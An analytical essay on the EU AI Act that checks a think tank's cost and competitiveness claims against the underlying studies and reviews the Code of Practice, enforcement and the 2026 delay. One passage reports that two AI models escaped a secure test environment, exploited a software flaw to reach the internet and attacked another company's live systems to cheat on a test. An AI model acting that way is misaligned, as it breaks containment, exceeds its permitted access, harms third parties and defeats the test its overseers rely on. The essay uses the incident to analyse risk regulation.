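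Some of the Center's advice was close to what the EU was already doing. Article 53, for example, requires different disclosures to the authorities, to companies building on a model and to the public. The Center worried that developers might have to publish their training data, but this did not happen. The Code, published in July 2025, includes measures for complying with existing copyright law, though the Center had wanted an assurance that these would add no new burden. It is hard to say whether the Code met the Center's request on international work, because the Center named no standard or test.

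The AI Office's approach matched the advice to proceed in stages. It promised not to treat companies that had signed the Code as breaking their commitments during the first year if they had not yet implemented all of them.

The Commission presents the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, and the EU did not make innovation its core focus. A company that doesn't sign can expect more requests for information. Meta, one of ITIF's donors, declined to sign anyway, as PPC Land reported.

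### Actual and speculative risk

The Center wanted duties to focus primarily on "known and observed risks", with speculative ones left mainly to research. The Code goes further and, by Maldonado's account, covers four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Act left little room for the Center's approach because its definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm as well as actual harm.

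In 2024, loss of control was the obvious risk to call speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face's live systems, all to cheat on the test they were taking. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's production systems.

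Under the Center's rule, this risk would have become a priority only after it had happened to someone. The Center could reply that cyberattacks were already an observed risk in 2024, and that a Code developed in stages would eventually have added loss of control. It could also point out that the broader duties had applied since August 2025 and did not prevent the attack. A single incident is also not evidence about the other speculative risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. But a risk moved from speculative to observed in less than two years, which is a good reason not to make companies' duties depend on the distinction.

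The incident also exposed a weakness in reporting, a subject the Center had not covered. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Commission's guidelines, these include serious security breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as a model copying out its own parameters. The guidelines are less clear about whether a model's attack on somebody else's servers counts.

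The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also complain to the Commission about its provider.

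These powers also apply to open models, but withdrawal will work poorly because the Commission cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The recital on contesting systemic-risk status, which Castro reprinted, says that compliance may be harder to secure after an open release and gives this as a reason for developers to contact the AI Office early.

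## The evidence on cost and European competitiveness

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act and long before there was a final text, Benjamin Mueller, then a senior policy analyst at the Center, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021) that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. He added that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

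These estimates are for the 2021 proposal, not the law the EU adopted. The final text adds duties for general-purpose models, which Mueller could not have counted, and an exemption in Article 6(3) that takes some systems out of the high-risk category.

### Where the €31 billion comes from

Mueller took his numbers from a study that the Commission had ordered from CEPS and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They then worked out what its developer would spend each year to meet the planned requirements on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight and accuracy:

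- 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, or €10,977;
- €500 for extra data;
- €5,000 for security testing;
- €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time employee.

The total is €29,277, or 17% of the cost of the system. Renda and colleagues applied that percentage to forecasts of AI investment in the EU. On the higher of their two forecasts, companies would invest €66.3 billion in 2025 and spend €11.4 billion of it on compliance. The yearly costs from 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, which is almost certainly Mueller's figure. (His €10.9 billion for 2025 is slightly lower than theirs, so he may have changed something.)

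But this was only the first step in the study's calculation. It covers every AI system in Europe, including those with no duties under the Act, and it assumes that no company already does any of the required work. The authors went on to correct for both, and then added the cost of conformity assessment. Adding up their yearly figures gives these totals:

| What the estimate covers | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
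| --- | --- |
| All AI systems, with no company already doing the work | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, after deducting existing practice and learning | €24.2 billion |
| Only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk | €2.4 billion |
| The same 10%, with conformity assessment | €4.4 billion |

In September 2021, CEPS called the Center's figure grossly exaggerated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, arguing that the main costs apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS is right, and although it was defending its own work, anyone can check the arithmetic.

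The Commission had already raised this objection with Mueller. He replied, in an exchange reported by the technology news site Tech Monitor, that the 10% was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed to the high-risk rules. The 10% is an assumption. The authors wrote that the true share was unknown, and the Commission's own range was 5% to 15%. But Mueller's 35% is the share of the economy in sectors where *some* uses of AI are high-risk. It includes all of education, for instance, though software that plans a school's timetable is not on the high-risk list. Even 35% would not support his total, which is based on 100%. With 35% in the last row of the table, the cost would be about €15 billion, half of what he claimed.

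CEPS also objected that Mueller had ignored work companies do anyway, such as checking that their software is accurate. When the Commission made the same point, Mueller replied that, if true, it "undermines the need for the law in the first place". He was partly right, because work that companies would do anyway is neither a cost nor a benefit of the Act. But Renda and colleagues deducted only 36% for 2025, and part of that was for companies getting better at complying. Most of the work was new, and both the costs and any benefits of the Act would come from it.

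The smaller total isn't the true cost either. Renda and colleagues left out outside legal advice and the cost of launching a product late, and called it "almost futile" to estimate the whole economy's one-off costs of adjusting to the law. The 36% figure is based on a guess that a company's existing practices could save it at most half the cost. CEPS conceded that the final Act might cost more or less than it had estimated.

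The claim about investment is weaker still. Mueller's "almost 20 percent" looks like the same 17%, rounded up. If so, he assumed that every euro spent on compliance is a euro less for AI, and that all AI investment bears the cost. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) also states in its introduction that the analysis leaves out the cost of deterring investment in European AI startups, which doesn't fit well with his claim.

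The €31 billion figure was still in use after the proposal stage. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a later article that calls for a delay to the Act, puts it in the headline. The article also cites an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies. Renda and colleagues estimated the same amount for high-risk compliance worldwide in 2025, before conformity assessment, and €0.7 billion for the EU. DIGITALEUROPE may have reached its number independently, but the match is a reason to check how it was calculated.

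### A small firm with one high-risk product

The €400,000 comes from the same study. Most of it is the cost of a quality management system, a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The Act requires every provider of high-risk systems to have one. Renda and colleagues got their figures from Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Setting up the system and taking the product through its assessment would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and upkeep would cost €71,400 a year. The higher setup estimate plus one year of upkeep comes to €401,450.

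This is the cost to the developer of a high-risk system, though Mueller wrote in the press release that it was the cost to a business that "deploys" one. An employer that buys a certified CV-screening tool has duties of its own, but it doesn't have to build a quality management system for the tool.

He also applied the figure to a small business, which Tech Monitor described as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. The study has a formula for companies of that size. It treats some costs as fixed and the rest as proportional to staff:

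total cost = fixed costs + variable costs × (employees ÷ 100)

For 50 employees and no existing system, the upper estimate is €235,625 + €165,825 × 0.5 ≈ €319,000. Mueller's 40% implies annual profits of about €1 million, so the results for the first year are:

| Company and product | First-year cost | Share of €1 million profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 employees, no existing system (the Center's upper figure) | €401,000 | 40% |
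| 50 employees, no existing system | €216,000–€319,000 | 22–32% |
| 50 employees, existing system | €159,000–€202,000 | 16–20% |
| 50 employees, existing system, upkeep not counted | €97,000–€140,000 | 10–14% |

The last row leaves out €62,400 for an employee to maintain the system. Renda and colleagues included this in their total for companies that already had a system, although they wrote elsewhere in the study that such companies would pay this anyway.

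Outside audits and reviews make up more than a quarter of the Center's figure. Under Article 43 of the final Act, providers of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring software, assess conformity themselves. A 50-person startup selling a CV-screening tool would therefore avoid those fees, reducing its first-year cost to between €156,000 and €231,000 even if it started without a quality management system.

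In its defence, the Commission said few companies would have to start from nothing. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff called it "misleading" to count the cost of these systems because most companies making AI already had them. Mueller replied that if established companies have such systems and new ones don't, the rule protects the established companies. This argument was better than his original estimate, and the Commission's own study supports it. Its authors thought small firms were less likely to have a system and warned that the cost might deter newcomers from high-risk AI. So the Center exaggerated the cost for a typical small firm, but it was right that a new one could face a serious expense.

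### What lawyers and companies found in 2025

Four years later, the European Parliament's industry committee asked for a study of how the Act fits with the EU's other digital laws. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) compared the texts, reviewed the literature and found a good deal of duplication. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan may have to assess the effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and on data protection under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The two assessments differ in scope and procedure, and different authorities supervise them. A cyberattack may also require reports under more than one law.

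Comparing the text of two laws can show that a company must do two assessments, but not how long the second one takes or whether the company drops a product because of it. Graux and colleagues wrote that it was too early to evaluate the AI Act's effectiveness. Much of the burden they describe comes from the combination of several laws, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the AI Act.

Interviews give more direct evidence of what companies do. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews conducted in September and October 2025 and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Most participants supported the Act's aims, and the software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. But some companies said they were limiting or avoiding high-risk AI, even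 when this meant losing business, and others described hesitant customers and slower product development.

This is the best evidence for Mueller's argument about deterrence, and it matches what some businesses had told Renda and colleagues in 2021. It shows that some companies respond to the Act this way, but not how many do or how much Europe loses as a result, because the researchers chose interviewees for variety rather than to form a representative sample. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The interviewees also had reasons to stress the burden while the EU was considering changes to the law.

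Some of what the companies said supports CEPS. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules it already followed. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that her company had always treated documentation as part of good engineering. But N26 complained about having to document the same work twice, and Zerhusen thought the Act might be among the greatest obstacles to innovation in European regulation, because a system's risk depends on how people use it and is hard to judge in advance. An estimate based on hours of paperwork doesn't account for that uncertainty.

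### Europe's share of computing power

In September 2026, Patrick Grady returned to European competitiveness in the Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet*. He wrote that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% for the United States, and that American investors put about ten times as much venture capital into AI in 2025 as EU investors did. He thought Europe was unlikely to gain an advantage in building the most powerful closed models, "in part because its regulatory policies make it harder to achieve the necessary scale", and advised it to concentrate on open models instead.

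Grady blamed regulation in general, not the AI Act specifically, and did not estimate how large that "part" is. The Act is a poor explanation for the gap, because most of the gap came before it. In 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, the EU received 7% of global AI investment and the United States 40%, according to a parliamentary motion quoted by Graux and colleagues. In 2024, American institutions produced 40 notable AI models and European institutions produced three. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

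Companies can react to a law before it applies, as the Bertelsmann interviews show, so the proposal may have discouraged some investment after 2021. But the Act gives companies little reason to put their data centres outside the EU, because it covers models sold in the EU wherever they are trained. A developer that moves its training from France to Texas still has the same duties if it wants European customers.

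To measure the Act's effect, researchers would need to compare how investment in Europe and in similar countries outside the EU changed after the main steps in the law's history. They would also have to separate the Act's effect from those of energy prices, access to capital and older laws such as the GDPR. Neither Grady's figures nor the two 2025 studies do this.

### American firms or European ones?

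Writing for ITIF eight days before Grady's article, Tanya Nagrath (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply so much of Europe's AI. By her figures, American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the systemic-risk threshold, seven are American and one is European. She feared that the costs and fines would leave American companies with less money to compete with China, whose companies sell little AI in Europe.

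Nagrath shows that American companies will probably pay a large share of the compliance costs, but not that the share is disproportionate. A company with most of the customers would pay most of the costs under almost any product law. She also gives no figure for what compliance costs American companies.

Her point about fines is stronger. The Act sets the maximum fine as a share of a company's worldwide turnover, even if AI is a small part of its business. Her example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. A 7% fine would be almost $20 billion, more than that AI revenue. But the 7% maximum is for banned practices. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, the maximum is 3%, or about $8.5 billion. That is still very large, but it is the most a company could be fined for breaking those rules, not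 the cost of complying with them.

Nagrath and Grady can both be right about who is harmed, since American companies may pay the most in total while small European companies pay the most relative to their size. An annual bill of €71,400 is negligible for Microsoft but is 7% of profits for the small business in Mueller's example. Graux and colleagues expected a similar pattern because multinationals can more easily absorb the costs.

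The stronger versions of the two claims are harder to reconcile. Mueller predicted in 2021 that the Act would help foreign competitors take market share from European businesses. But if the Act burdened American companies most, relative to their size, it should help their European rivals. ITIF and the Center could argue that the Act slows every company that sells in Europe, which benefits companies that don't. That argument would be about growth or China, and it would not explain why Europe is behind the United States.

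### The delay of 2026

The digital omnibus of July 2026 gave providers of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as the CV-screening tool, another 16 months, until December 2027. Providers of high-risk systems that are part of regulated products got another year, until August 2028. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission's power to fine model providers began on schedule. The companies central to Nagrath's argument therefore got no relief from their duties as model developers. Two months after the omnibus took effect, she was still urging Europe to "simplify its regulatory framework".

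The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Bertelsmann interviews support this. Doreen Soeder of Tiplu, a medical software company, said that nobody had yet designated a body to audit systems under the Act, so her company did not know what to do now and what to postpone.

The Commission also came under political pressure in July 2025, when 45 European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, sent a letter asking it to "stop the clock". Graux and colleagues cite both this letter and one from 52 civil society organisations, experts and academics who opposed any delay. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, told the Bertelsmann researchers that businesses had helped to cause the delays and were now using them as a reason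 to reopen the law.

The omnibus supports the complaint that the EU set deadlines it could not meet. It is much weaker evidence of lost innovation, because lawmakers would have had good reason to wait for the standards even if compliance were cheap. To measure the loss, someone would have to compare the number of products that companies abandoned or launched late with what would have happened without the Act. A delay can even hurt companies that prepared early. Zerhusen complained that companies taking the law seriously were spending heavily while others ignored it, and the omnibus gave those others another 16 months. Because of the delay, any figure for what the high-risk rules cost a company like hers will be partly a forecast until December 2027.
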